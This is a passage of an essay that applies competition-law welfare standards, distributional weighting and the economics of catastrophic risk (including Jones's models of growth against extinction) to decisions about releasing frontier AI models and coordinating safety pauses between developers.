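Using Townley's formula, the Commissioner calculated that the result would reverse at a weight of 1.6 ($69.7 million divided by $43.5 million). He counted only the $3 million of deadweight loss from higher prices. With the full $6 million, the weight falls to 1.5. Townley said that an economist couldn't determine the correct weight and that this was the Tribunal's job.

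The merged firm's sales were $585 million a year. The merger needed savings of about 1 percent of sales to pass the total surplus standard, and about 8 percent to pass the consumer surplus standard, which counts the customers' loss in full. Its savings were 5 percent of sales, which is a lot for a merger but well short of what the consumer surplus standard required.

This gap is the core of Williamson's 1968 trade-off. A saving applies to every unit the merged firm still sells, while deadweight loss arises only on units that customers stop buying. For a merger between firms that were already competitive, Dr Schwartz gave the usual approximation, in which the deadweight loss is half the square of the percentage price rise, times the elasticity of demand, times sales. Elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. With a price rise of 8 percent, an elasticity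 of 1.5 and sales of $585 million, the formula gives $2.8 million, close to the Commissioner's figure. The transfer depends on the price rise itself rather than its square, so it is much larger than the deadweight loss when the price rise is small. For a 10 percent price rise and an elasticity of 1, the American authors Fisher and Lande, whom the Tribunal quoted, put the transfer at 20 times the deadweight loss.

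The approximation fails if prices were already above the competitive level, as in the second version of the gas example. The Commissioner made this argument at the first hearing and gave much larger estimates of the deadweight loss, $23.4 million for a price rise of 4 percent and $54.9 million for a rise of 9 percent. The Tribunal excluded these estimates because no expert had presented them and the merging firms had no chance to respond. It later admitted that measuring the loss this way might have changed its first decision. With a deadweight loss of $54.9 million, the merger fails under the total surplus standard too.

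The merger would also have passed the stricter consumer surplus standard on the firms' own estimates. Superior and ICG calculated a deadweight loss of $1.8 million and a transfer of $23.7 million, and said even these were overstated. The total of $25.5 million is less than the savings. The choice of standard decided the case only because the Tribunal settled on intermediate estimates, under which the merger passed one standard and failed the other.

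### Arguments for counting everyone equally

Owners' welfare counts too, and owners are often customers themselves. Profits end up in dividends, pension funds and taxes, and Williamson argued in 1977 that this weakens the idea of a single "producer" interest set against the public. In some markets the customers are also richer than the owners, and the Tribunal suggested airlines, taxis and ski resorts as examples. A rule that always protects buyers would sometimes move money from poorer owners to richer customers.

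This is a good argument against always favouring buyers, but it doesn't show that the two groups should count equally. Townley objected that both fixed standards assign the weights before anyone has looked at who gains and who loses. *The Efficiency Defence and Its Interpretation in Superior Propane* (2006) argues that the transfer would run from consumers to wealthier producers, and that even balancing weights would permit this. It proposes that merging firms be allowed to keep their cost savings but generally not to raise their prices, which is close to the modified price standard.

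Defenders of total surplus also say that governments have better ways to help the poor. The Economic Council of Canada, whose 1969 report led to the efficiencies defence, wanted competition policy to concentrate on efficiency. It thought that taxes and government payments could redistribute income faster and more widely than merger decisions. One judge had worried that two drug companies might merge and raise the price of a life-saving drug, and the Tribunal answered that Parliament had already created a board to limit the prices of patented medicines. That is a strong answer for drugs, but for propane the Tribunal could say only that the government was free to regulate the price, which does not help low-income households if the government never does so.

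One of the Tribunal's arguments concerned buyers with market power. Suppose customers band together and force the price of a product below the competitive level, and the sellers then merge and push it back up. The customers lose, yet the Commissioner's lawyers accepted that this loss might not count against the merger. The Tribunal asked why it would not count if the purpose of the law was to protect consumers. It reasoned that competitive prices are valuable because they lead to an efficient use of resources, whether or not they are low or fair. A supporter of the consumer standard could reply that the law can protect buyers from unfair prices without entitling them to impose unfair prices on sellers, but that reply depends on an idea of fairness as well as on consumers' interests.

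Another worry was that the defence would almost never succeed if savings had to outweigh the transfer as well as the deadweight loss. In 1993 a former official of the competition authority reported that its head didn't know of any merger whose savings would have done so. The Commissioner worried instead that under total surplus a firm could justify a harmful merger by getting rid of a president and a vice-president. The Tribunal replied that savings had to "offset" the effects as well as exceed them, so savings that were only slightly larger might not be enough. It never said how large the margin had to be.

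### Arguments for putting buyers first

The legal argument for buyers began with the Act's stated purposes, which included competitive prices for consumers. The parliamentary record is less helpful to them. In 1986 a committee voted three to two against an amendment that would have made competitive prices and choice for consumers the Act's first purpose, and it refused to delete the efficiencies defence. The Tribunal read these votes as a decision to put efficiency ahead of consumers. The committee could equally have wanted several purposes with no fixed order, as the government's spokesman suggested when he called the defence a balancing of benefits against costs.

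Buyers had a better argument about how the burden was distributed. By Townley's figures, bottled propane made up 1.68 percent of household spending in the poorest fifth and 0.07 percent in the richest, so a price rise would hurt poor customers most relative to their means. But 29 percent of the richest households bought it, compared with fewer than 5 percent of the poorest, so most of the extra money would not come from the poor. The figures also covered only household purchases, which were about a tenth of sales.

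The Federal Court of Appeal worried about customers who couldn't easily switch fuels. It reasoned that when customers have no choice but to keep buying, a price rise causes little deadweight loss, so the total surplus standard makes it easier to approve mergers among sellers of necessities. Dr Schwartz thought this was a mistake, because a firm raises its price by more when its customers are trapped. In the estimates before the Tribunal, residential prices rose by 8 percent with an elasticity of 1.5 and by only 2.1 percent with an elasticity of 2.5, and the deadweight loss was larger in the first case. He was right about the economics, but his figures also mean that trapped customers face the largest price rises, and the total surplus standard doesn't count the extra money they pay as a loss.

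Buyers might be less concerned if the savings reached them. A 1971 bill, a forerunner of the 1986 law, would have required merging firms to pass a substantial part of the savings on to the public through lower prices or better products. Later bills dropped the requirement. The government's spokesman told the committee that it would be hard to monitor and that competition would make firms pass the savings on unless the loss of competition was overwhelming. This was weak reassurance, because a company needed the defence only if its merger had already been found to reduce competition substantially.

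### What "consumer welfare" means in the United States

The United States had the same argument, made harder because both sides used the same words. Its antitrust law had no explicit efficiencies defence. Guidelines that the US competition agencies revised in 1997 allowed savings to count if they would reverse the potential harm to consumers, and the agencies normally checked this market by market. The Canadian Tribunal, by contrast, added up savings and harms across the whole country, so savings in Ontario could offset higher prices in Nova Scotia. According to the Tribunal, by 2002 the only mergers that US courts had allowed because of savings were between non-profit hospitals.

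In *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), Robert Bork argued that consumer welfare was the only proper goal of antitrust law, but he counted owners as consumers, so his test was in effect a total surplus standard. Robert Lande and others replied that Congress had wanted to stop powerful firms from taking money from their customers, which makes the transfer itself a harm. Bork's followers and Lande's could therefore both endorse "consumer welfare" yet disagree about the propane merger.

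Lande, writing with Alan Fisher in 1983, concluded that comparing savings with harm case by case was unworkable and preferred fixed rules based on market share. Richard Posner, a judge with views much closer to Bork's, also thought courts should avoid comparing gains and losses directly because they were too hard to measure. The Canadian case gives some support to these doubts. It took more than four years, and the most important estimate, the deadweight loss when prices were already high, never got a proper hearing.

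More recent critics object to the focus on buyers itself. In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, argued that short-term prices are a poor guide to the harm a dominant platform can do. It can sell below cost until its rivals give up, or use its control over the sellers who depend on it to compete against them. She proposed looking instead at market structure and at whether competition still worked. Other critics point to workers, whose wages a dominant employer can hold down without charging its customers more. Defenders such as Herbert Hovenkamp reply that the consumer standard, properly applied, covers output, quality and innovation as well as price, and that judges who must pursue several goals at once have little to guide them when the goals conflict. The Canadian judges had that difficulty with section 1.1. But the critics are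 right that a company can seriously harm people who never buy anything from it, and with AI those people may bear most of the danger.

### The standards applied to an AI release

Under a total surplus standard, a frontier developer would count everyone affected by a model, including users, shareholders, patients who benefit from research and third parties exposed to an attack. Anthropic's phrase "the world at large" is closest to this standard. Customers' payments would cancel out as transfers to the company, so its revenue would not measure benefit. Superior passed the standard easily because deadweight loss is usually small when a price rises by a few percent. There is no similar reason to expect an AI model's dangers to be small compared with its benefits.

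Counting everyone also requires deciding whether to include people in other countries. The Tribunal held that the Act covered only effects in Canada, so savings and losses in foreign markets were irrelevant. A national regulator that treated AI the same way would ignore deaths abroad, even though a model or a pathogen can cross borders more easily than propane.

Under a consumer standard, a release passes if the model's users end up better off, which they probably do if the model is capable and cheap. An attack on people who don't use it would not count. In merger law, the consumer surplus standard protected propane customers because they were the ones who would be harmed, but a users-only rule for AI would approve releases that a standard counting everyone might forbid. To keep the protection, a regulator would have to ask whether the people exposed to the danger end up worse off. A release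 could still pass, for example if the model helped defenders against cyberattacks more than it helped attackers.

The balancing weights approach counts everyone's welfare and can give more weight to people exposed to the risk. Suppose a release is worth $900 million a year to users and owners, and third parties face expected losses of $300 million, assuming deaths can be given a dollar value. The losses outweigh the gains only if a dollar lost by third parties counts more than three times as much as a dollar gained by users and owners. A developer could publish that threshold without defending any particular weight, and readers could judge whether the right weight is higher. The developer would first need a figure for the benefits, which Anthropic's risk-benefit determinations so far have not included.

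## Gains to some people against losses to others

A propane merger mainly affected customers and owners, but an AI release affects owners, paying users, free users, workers whose tasks the model can do, third parties, and people in countries where few can use it. The evidence on how these groups have fared is uneven, and much of it shows what happened as AI spread but does not establish what AI caused.

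### Who has gained and lost so far

Owners of AI companies have some of the clearest gains. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. The sellers have already been paid, though the price was based more on what investors expected from future models than on what existing ones had earned.

Users have gained too, including those who pay nothing. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI gave Americans $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. They worked out how much people would want in return for giving up the tools for a month, about $98 on average, and multiplied that by the number of users and by twelve. This method captures the value of free use, which sales figures leave out. But the estimate is uncertain, because people may answer such questions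 carelessly. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising its own proposals, warns that answers about what people would pay are often biased.

The evidence on workers conflicts. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records to follow American workers after late 2022. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to other workers, even after the researchers allowed for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. This pattern is consistent with AI doing tasks that firms used to give to beginners, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign AI to firms, and higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic may also have hurt young programmers.

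Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time, but the study found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries, and more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Beginners can lose even when the average effect is close to zero, so these results don't refute the American one. Both studies also cover a period when models were weaker than those now on sale.

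Some third parties have already suffered losses. Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 that a criminal had used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms. The tool's role is fairly clear, though nobody knows how many of the thefts the criminal would have managed without it. Many more people have lost a little through higher electricity bills. The independent monitor of PJM, the largest American grid operator, estimated that existing and forecast demand from data centres had added $9.3 billion to what customers would pay for generating capacity in 2025–26. It reached this figure by recalculating the auction results without that demand, which measures the effect of data centres better than comparing prices before and after would. Most of what customers lose goes to the owners of power stations.

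Judging by use, people in poorer countries have gained less. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25 percent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI, compared with 14 percent in poorer ones. Poor electricity and internet connections explain part of that gap, so a developer couldn't close it just by opening its service to everyone. Models that anyone can download help more, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, because local developers can run them offline and adapt them to languages that large companies neglect. But people who never use a model could still be infected by a pathogen that someone designs with it.

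It is an open question whether AI systems have interests that should count in comparing gains with losses, and no frontier developer's published determination gives any such interests a weight.

### Weighting a dollar by who receives it

Under the total surplus standard, a dollar counts the same whoever gets it. Distributional weights change that, on the ground that an extra $1,000 does more for a poor household than for a rich one. The usual formula is

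w = (reference income / own income)^η

The reference is normally the national median income, so a household at the median has a weight of 1. The exponent η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. If η is 0, everyone's weight is 1. If η is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of their next dollar, so a 1 percent raise is worth the same to everybody. If η is 1.4, doubling someone's income cuts the value of their next dollar to 38 percent of what it was.

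In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model that does routine legal work. Law firms' customers and owners, whose household income is $100,000, gain $110 million a year. Paralegals, whose household income is $50,000, lose $50 million in wages that they cannot replace. The median income is $75,000.

| η | Weight of gainers | Weight of paralegals | Weighted gain ($ million) | Weighted loss ($ million) | Net ($ million) |
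|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 110 | 50 | +60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 82.5 | 75 | +7.5 |
| 1.4 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 73.5 | 88.2 | −14.7 |

The release passes comfortably when all dollars count equally, passes narrowly at 1 and fails at 1.4. The result changes at about 1.14, a break-even figure like the one the balancing weights approach produced in *Superior Propane*.

How the people who gain are grouped matters as much as the exponent. Suppose half of the $110 million goes to owners with an income of $400,000, and the rest to customers with an income of $100,000. At an η of 1, the owners' half shrinks to $10 million and the total weighted gain falls to $52 million, so the release fails at that exponent too. A developer that reported one average for "people who benefit" would hide this.

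Governments have tried to use the formula. In *Circular A-4* (2023), the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) let American regulators weight costs and benefits by income, with an η of 1.4. Agencies that did so also had to show the traditional figures. OMB argued that the traditional sum is itself weighted, since it sets every weight at 1. It also told agencies to include both sides of a transfer in a weighted analysis, because a transfer between people with different weights no longer cancels out.

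OMB made an exception for deaths. Regulators value a small reduction in the risk of death at the same amount for everyone, and OMB told them not to apply income weights to that amount. It reasoned that people's willingness to pay for safety rises with income at the same rate as the weight falls, so the two effects cancel and a uniform value already includes the weights. Critics dispute that the two rates are equal. Even so, the uniform value counts each death the same whatever the victim earned, which is a sensible principle for AI risk.

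President Trump told OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version in *Executive Order 14192*, signed on 31 January 2025. The 2003 version encourages agencies to describe who gains and who loses, but doesn't mention weights. But Robinson noted in *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025) that OMB had not yet rescinded Circular A-94, a companion document for federal spending with similar content to the 2023 circular.

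Britain still recommends weighting, with an exponent of 1.3. HM Treasury requires officials who use weights to show weighted and unweighted figures side by side, and it counts only UK residents, with a few exceptions such as foreign aid. But Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu's *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* (2026) examined 907 American, British and EU analyses from 2016 to 2020 and found five that used weights. All five were among the 489 British analyses, and most concerned policies meant mainly to redistribute income. Only three of the 907 calculated the net benefit for any particular group, a figure that weighting requires.

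### Objections to weighting

Economists who object to weighting say that governments have better ways to help the poor, as defenders of total surplus said of mergers. At an η of 1.4, a household on $25,000 has a weight of about 4.7, so an agency could justify spending up to $116,000 to protect that household's $25,000 house. The family would be better off with half the money in cash. As with propane, the objection holds only if someone sends the cash, and the paralegals have no claim on the law firms' customers. Weighting may also discourage some people with low earnings from earning more, as a tax does, because it shifts money towards people who earn less.

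Nobody knows the right exponent either. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 but uses 1.0 to compare people today with richer people later. The Treasury uses 1.3 to compare rich and poor people today. The invented legal model passes at 1.0 and fails at 1.3.

The data are often too poor to support the calculation. An agency has to know who bears a cost after firms have passed part of it to customers and part to workers. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) examines these modelling and data problems in the 2023 circular, and OMB itself warned against relying on a weighted figure that was less informative than the ordinary one. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reports that most of the nine experts the government asked to comment thought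 the changes to distributional analysis ill-advised. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), however, argues that the method's time has come. Its author worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

For AI, the choice of reference population matters more than any of this. With an η of 1.4, a dollar to a household with a tenth of the reference income counts 25 times as much as a dollar to a household at the reference income. Effects on the poorest people would dominate a calculation that covered the whole world, and a few extra dollars of benefit to them would outweigh large gains to American subscribers. The calculation would also have to count the danger to people who have received hardly any of the benefit. Income weights don't capture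 what is objectionable about imposing that danger, because they adjust for how much a person has but not for whether the person agreed to the risk.

### When gains in one market excuse losses in another

American merger law mostly does not let one group's gain excuse another's loss. In *U. S. v. Philadelphia Nat. Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a merger between two of Philadelphia's largest banks. The banks argued that a bigger bank could compete with New York's banks for very large loans and would bring business to the city. The Court rejected both arguments, holding that a merger that reduced competition for ordinary customers in Philadelphia was unlawful even if borrowers elsewhere gained. It worried that if gains elsewhere could justify a merger, every firm could keep merging until it was as large as the industry's leader. Crane, in *Balancing Effects Across Markets*, reads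 the case as a ban on weighing a merger's good effects in one market against its bad effects in another.

Fortune (2026) reported that 12 state attorneys general were relying on the ruling in their suit to block Paramount's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which the Justice Department had already allowed.

Critics think the rule makes the result depend on how judges define a market. Kaplow (2026) gives the case of a merger that does a small harm in one market and enormous good in another. The rule forbids it, yet the same merger would be lawful if someone had defined the two markets as one. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court did treat shops and cardholders as two sides of a single market, so the rewards that cardholders received could count against the fees that shops paid. Yun (2023), in *Reevaluating Out of Market Efficiencies in Antitrust*, objects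 that the rule gives savings "a second-class status", and notes that many lawyers apply it to conduct unrelated to mergers.

The critics are right that market boundaries are a poor guide to whose welfare matters. But the rule reflects a moral concern that adding up gains and losses misses. A small business in Philadelphia that pays more for its loan gains nothing when a corporation in New York gets a cheaper one, and nobody asked the business to make that sacrifice.

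European law takes a middle position. Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but its third paragraph exempts those that improve production or promote technical or economic progress "while allowing consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit". An exempt agreement must also restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. The European Commission takes "fair share" to mean that the consumers who bear the restriction must, as a group, end up no worse off. Gains elsewhere can count only to the extent that they go to largely the same consumers. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors give the example of drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel but also breathe the cleaner air. By contrast, people who pay more for clothes made from sustainable cotton don't usually live where the cotton grows, so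 they don't benefit from the cleaner soil there.

### Safety agreements between AI developers

Competition law directly affects AI safety when rival developers want to agree on precautions. They might, for example, notify each other whenever a new model fails a safety test, and all stop developing models of that kind until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks such a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available. He also thinks a court could easily treat it as an agreement to restrict output, which is among the most serious offences in American antitrust law.

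In a hypothetical case, a pause that makes users wait six months for a better model costs them $200 million. It also reduces the expected losses from attacks by $1 billion, spread evenly over everyone exposed. Leaving aside the developers' profits, someone who counts everybody's welfare equally would approve the pause.

An American court that followed *Philadelphia National Bank* would have trouble counting the $1 billion, because most of the people who gain are not customers in the market where the developers have restricted output. The Supreme Court has also rejected a defense based on safety. In 1978 an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition led to dangerous buildings. The Court said that only Congress could decide that competition was bad for a particular kind of product. A narrow pause might fare better, because the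 engineers' rule covered ordinary work rather than a specific danger, but a company would take a legal risk by relying on that difference.

The result of the European test depends on what share of the people protected are also users. If users make up 10 percent of those exposed, they receive $100 million of the extra safety but lose $200 million from the pause, so the agreement fails. At 30 percent they receive $300 million and it passes. The break-even point is 20 percent. Oddly, the agreement would therefore become easier to defend as more people used AI, even though the danger to everyone else stayed the same.

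In 2013 the Dutch competition authority examined a joint plan by power companies to close five old coal-fired power stations. It concluded that electricity customers would lose more from higher prices than they would gain from cleaner air. It gave no credit for the cut in carbon dioxide, because the EU limits total emissions with tradable permits, and other companies could have used the permits that the closed stations no longer needed. Similarly, a pause among three AI developers may not reduce risk if a fourth carries on and takes their customers.

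Both tests were designed for agreements that leave customers worse off, and both assume that customers had a fair claim to what they lose. That assumption is weaker here, because a user who waits six months for a model could have had it earlier only by exposing strangers to danger. A patient who needed a drug that the model would have helped to find has a much stronger complaint. There is also good reason to be suspicious of agreements to slow down, because they save companies money and shield them from competition, and companies could use "safety" as cover for a cartel.

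Users lose nothing from many safety agreements. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, reports of incidents and near misses, shared computing power for safety work, and common standards. He quotes a 2023 EU regulation on research cooperation, according to which consumers can generally expect such cooperation to bring better or cheaper products. A pause in development offers consumers neither. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already on the market, and Felstead suspects fear of regulators may have been one reason.

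For the harder agreements, he proposes amending the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act already gives joint research projects a more lenient legal test and lower damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could allow restrictions tied to a specific danger, provided they were public, temporary and open to review. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. These conditions would address much of the worry about cartels, since they would exclude an open-ended pause with no published trigger.

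### Limits that a favourable total cannot override

Some rules protect individuals even when harming them would produce a net gain. The simplest is to pay the losers. The Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, and critics reply that the winners should actually pay. Anthropic agreed to such a payment in September 2025, when it settled a claim by authors whose works it had downloaded from pirate libraries for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. Unlike those authors, displaced workers usually have no lawsuit, legal right or defendant with money. The United States long had a programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, but in 2022 Congress let it lapse for new applicants.

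Compensation works badly for catastrophic risks. The dead can't receive it, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company that owed it. A duty to pay can also become permission for a company to do anything it can afford. Requiring developers to buy insurance would reduce the bankruptcy problem, but only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

Another possible limit is consent. Surgeons need it from the patient, and nobody else can accept a 1 percent risk of death on her behalf for the sake of a cure. A person who signs up for a chatbot has arguably accepted some of its faults, but third parties have accepted nothing, and no developer could ask eight billion of them. If each had a veto, nobody could build a power station or fly an aeroplane over a town. Most societies settle such questions by letting legislatures consent on behalf of their citizens, but a parliament in one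 country can't accept a pandemic risk for the citizens of another.

Radiation protection limits the dose each person may receive, whether or not they consent to more. The International Commission on Radiological Protection first asks whether a practice does more good than harm, and then whether doses are as low as reasonably achievable. It also caps each person's dose, because the people exposed may not be the ones who benefit. For members of the public, the cap on planned exposure is 1 millisievert a year. At the commission's rough figure of a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, each year at that limit adds about a 1 in 20,000 chance of eventual death. Workers may receive an average of 20 millisieverts a year. Patients have no cap, because the medical benefit goes to the person who receives the dose.

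AI has no equivalent of the badge that records a worker's radiation dose, so a regulator would have to rely on estimates of risk that differ by factors of a hundred or more. A cap on individual risk also fails to limit the worst danger, which is rare mass deaths. The hypothetical attacks described at the start caused 220 expected deaths a year, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 36 million for each of eight billion people. Britain's safety regulator regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, so 10,000 people could die every fifty years or so while everyone's risk stayed well within the limit. Individual caps therefore work best for dangers concentrated on a few people, such as those who live near a laboratory, and mass deaths need a separate limit.

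Medical researchers follow a stricter rule. Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the search for knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of the people taking part in a study. Researchers may not deceive a dozen participants even if the trial would save thousands of future patients. Some critics of AI companies describe public releases as experiments on people who never enrolled. This is partly right, since developers do learn about a model's dangers by releasing it. But the rule covers participants whom a researcher has selected and can ask for consent. If it covered everyone a new product might affect, it would have blocked the first cars. Developers would also have to count the harm from releasing a model but not the harm from withholding it from people who need it.

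The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a more general test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject, and each objection has to come from an individual. Nobody may add up many small complaints to outweigh one large one. In his example, a technician called Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks, and the staff can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they must interrupt it, however many people are watching. By the same reasoning, helping any number of people write emails slightly faster could not justify one person's death.

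How strong a person's complaint against an AI release is depends on whether we judge it before the release or after the harm. After an attack, the victims have an overwhelming complaint against almost any release that contributed to it, but the families of road accident victims have the same complaint against driving. Before the release, nobody knows who the victims will be, and each person faces only a tiny risk along with some chance of benefit. The philosopher Johann Frick has defended judging complaints beforehand, partly because this permits things like mass vaccination that harm a few unidentified people. Judged this way, the person with the strongest complaint against an AI release is someone who bears the risk and gets nothing, which describes a farmer with no internet connection better than a programmer in California. But this test doesn't always favour caution, because a patient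 who will die next year without a new drug may have a stronger complaint against delay than anyone has against a very small risk.

Scanlon's refusal to add up different people's claims is the most disputed part of his theory. If a rescuer can save either one stranger or five, most people think the number matters, and Scanlon has to treat it as something like a tie-breaker between equally strong claims. A regulator choosing between a danger to a hundred people and the same danger to a million would want the numbers to count for more than that.

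### Whether the public accepts the pace

Surveys come closest to asking third parties directly. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In Pew's survey of 25 countries that year, a median of 34 percent were mainly concerned and 16 percent mainly excited. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy and lowest in South Korea.

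People can be concerned about AI and still want it developed, so questions about speed are more useful. Gallup reported in 2025 that 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults the same year. It found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. The institute's wording may have pushed people towards caution, but Gallup, which does not campaign for such limits, also found that most people put safety rules ahead of speed.

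Respondents to these polls weren't told what they might lose through delay. Someone who favours slower development in a telephone interview might answer differently if told that it meant her son would wait two more years for a treatment he needed. The polls also leave out many of the people with the strongest complaint. Most of the 25 countries in Pew's survey were rich or middle-income, where people are more likely to have used the models they were judging.

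## Risks of catastrophe and the interests of future people

Governments routinely put a monetary value on preventing deaths, and the method works well for small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It measures what people would pay to avoid a small risk, not what they would accept in exchange for their lives.

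The price people put on small risks of death can't simply be scaled up to large ones. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death would be worth $100,000 to each American, more than the roughly $85,000 the economy produces per person in a year. Avoiding certain death would be worth about 118 years of that output, more than most people could pay. Few people would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death, because they wouldn't be alive to use the money.

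Adding up dollars gives an absurd result for human extinction. If each life were valued at $10 million and AI were expected to add more than that to everyone's lifetime income, the gain would exceed the loss from killing everyone, even though people must be alive to earn the income. The Kaldor-Hicks test does not work either, because no winners would be left to compensate anyone. Nobody could learn from the mistake, whereas the survivors of a pandemic can rebuild and change the rules.

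### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, avoids the absurdity by measuring wellbeing instead of dollars and multiplying it by the chance that anyone survives to enjoy it. He uses a standard formula for the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets in a year from consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

The exponent γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, as η did in the income weights described earlier. Death has a value of zero, and the constant ū sets how much better being alive is. To choose ū, Jones spreads the $10 million over the 40 years a typical 40-year-old has left, which makes a year of life worth $250,000, or about six times an American's yearly consumption.

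If γ is 2 and today's consumption is set at 1, the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. A year of life is then worth 6 today and 7 with infinite wealth. Since unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better, a person with a good life should not risk much of it for that wealth. If γ is 1, the formula uses the logarithm of consumption, which has no upper limit, so enough wealth can justify almost any gamble.

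In the first version of the model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile if that gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of extinction multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If the yearly chance is 1 percent, the expected loss starts at 6 percent. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose, and society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With γ at 1, that happens after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and humanity has run a 1 in 3 risk of extinction. With γ at 2, it happens after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly chance is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent from the outset, so society should never start.

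Jones says he made up both yearly risks. His second version doesn't need them, because he works out the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting in return for faster growth. With γ at 2, total welfare over time is

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + growth rate)

The 0.02 combines a 1 percent yearly death rate with a 1 percent allowance for impatience, net of births. Without AI, growth is 2 percent and welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI, growth is 10 percent and welfare is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival multiplied by 341.7 exceeds 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption tomorrow would raise welfare to only 350 and the highest acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

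The result changes if AI also helps people live longer. Halving the death rate replaces 0.02 with 0.015 in the AI case, which raises welfare to 458 and the cut-off to 29 percent. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do, so they can offset a danger to life much more effectively.

| γ | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
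| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The formula gives a cut-off of about 12 percent for growth alone when the exponent is 1.4, the value the White House chose for income weights in 2023. Poorer people have more to gain from extra consumption, so Jones expects them to accept larger gambles than rich people would.

Estimates of the risk fall on both sides of these cut-offs. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 percent, with no stated date. With γ at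 2, a 10 percent risk is far too high if AI only makes people richer, but acceptable if it halves the death rate. A developer that claims the benefits justify such a risk is therefore relying mostly on medical gains, and would need evidence that they will come.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Society can also pay to reduce the danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of advanced AI as given. His main case assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year of national output would remove half of the removable part. He finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of its output every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

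That is a large sum for a third of a percentage point, about 40 times what the United States gave up by restricting activity in response to COVID-19. The disease had a death rate of about 0.3 percent, and the country gave up nearly 4 percent of one year's output. Jones uses that response as a benchmark but doesn't claim that it was the right size.

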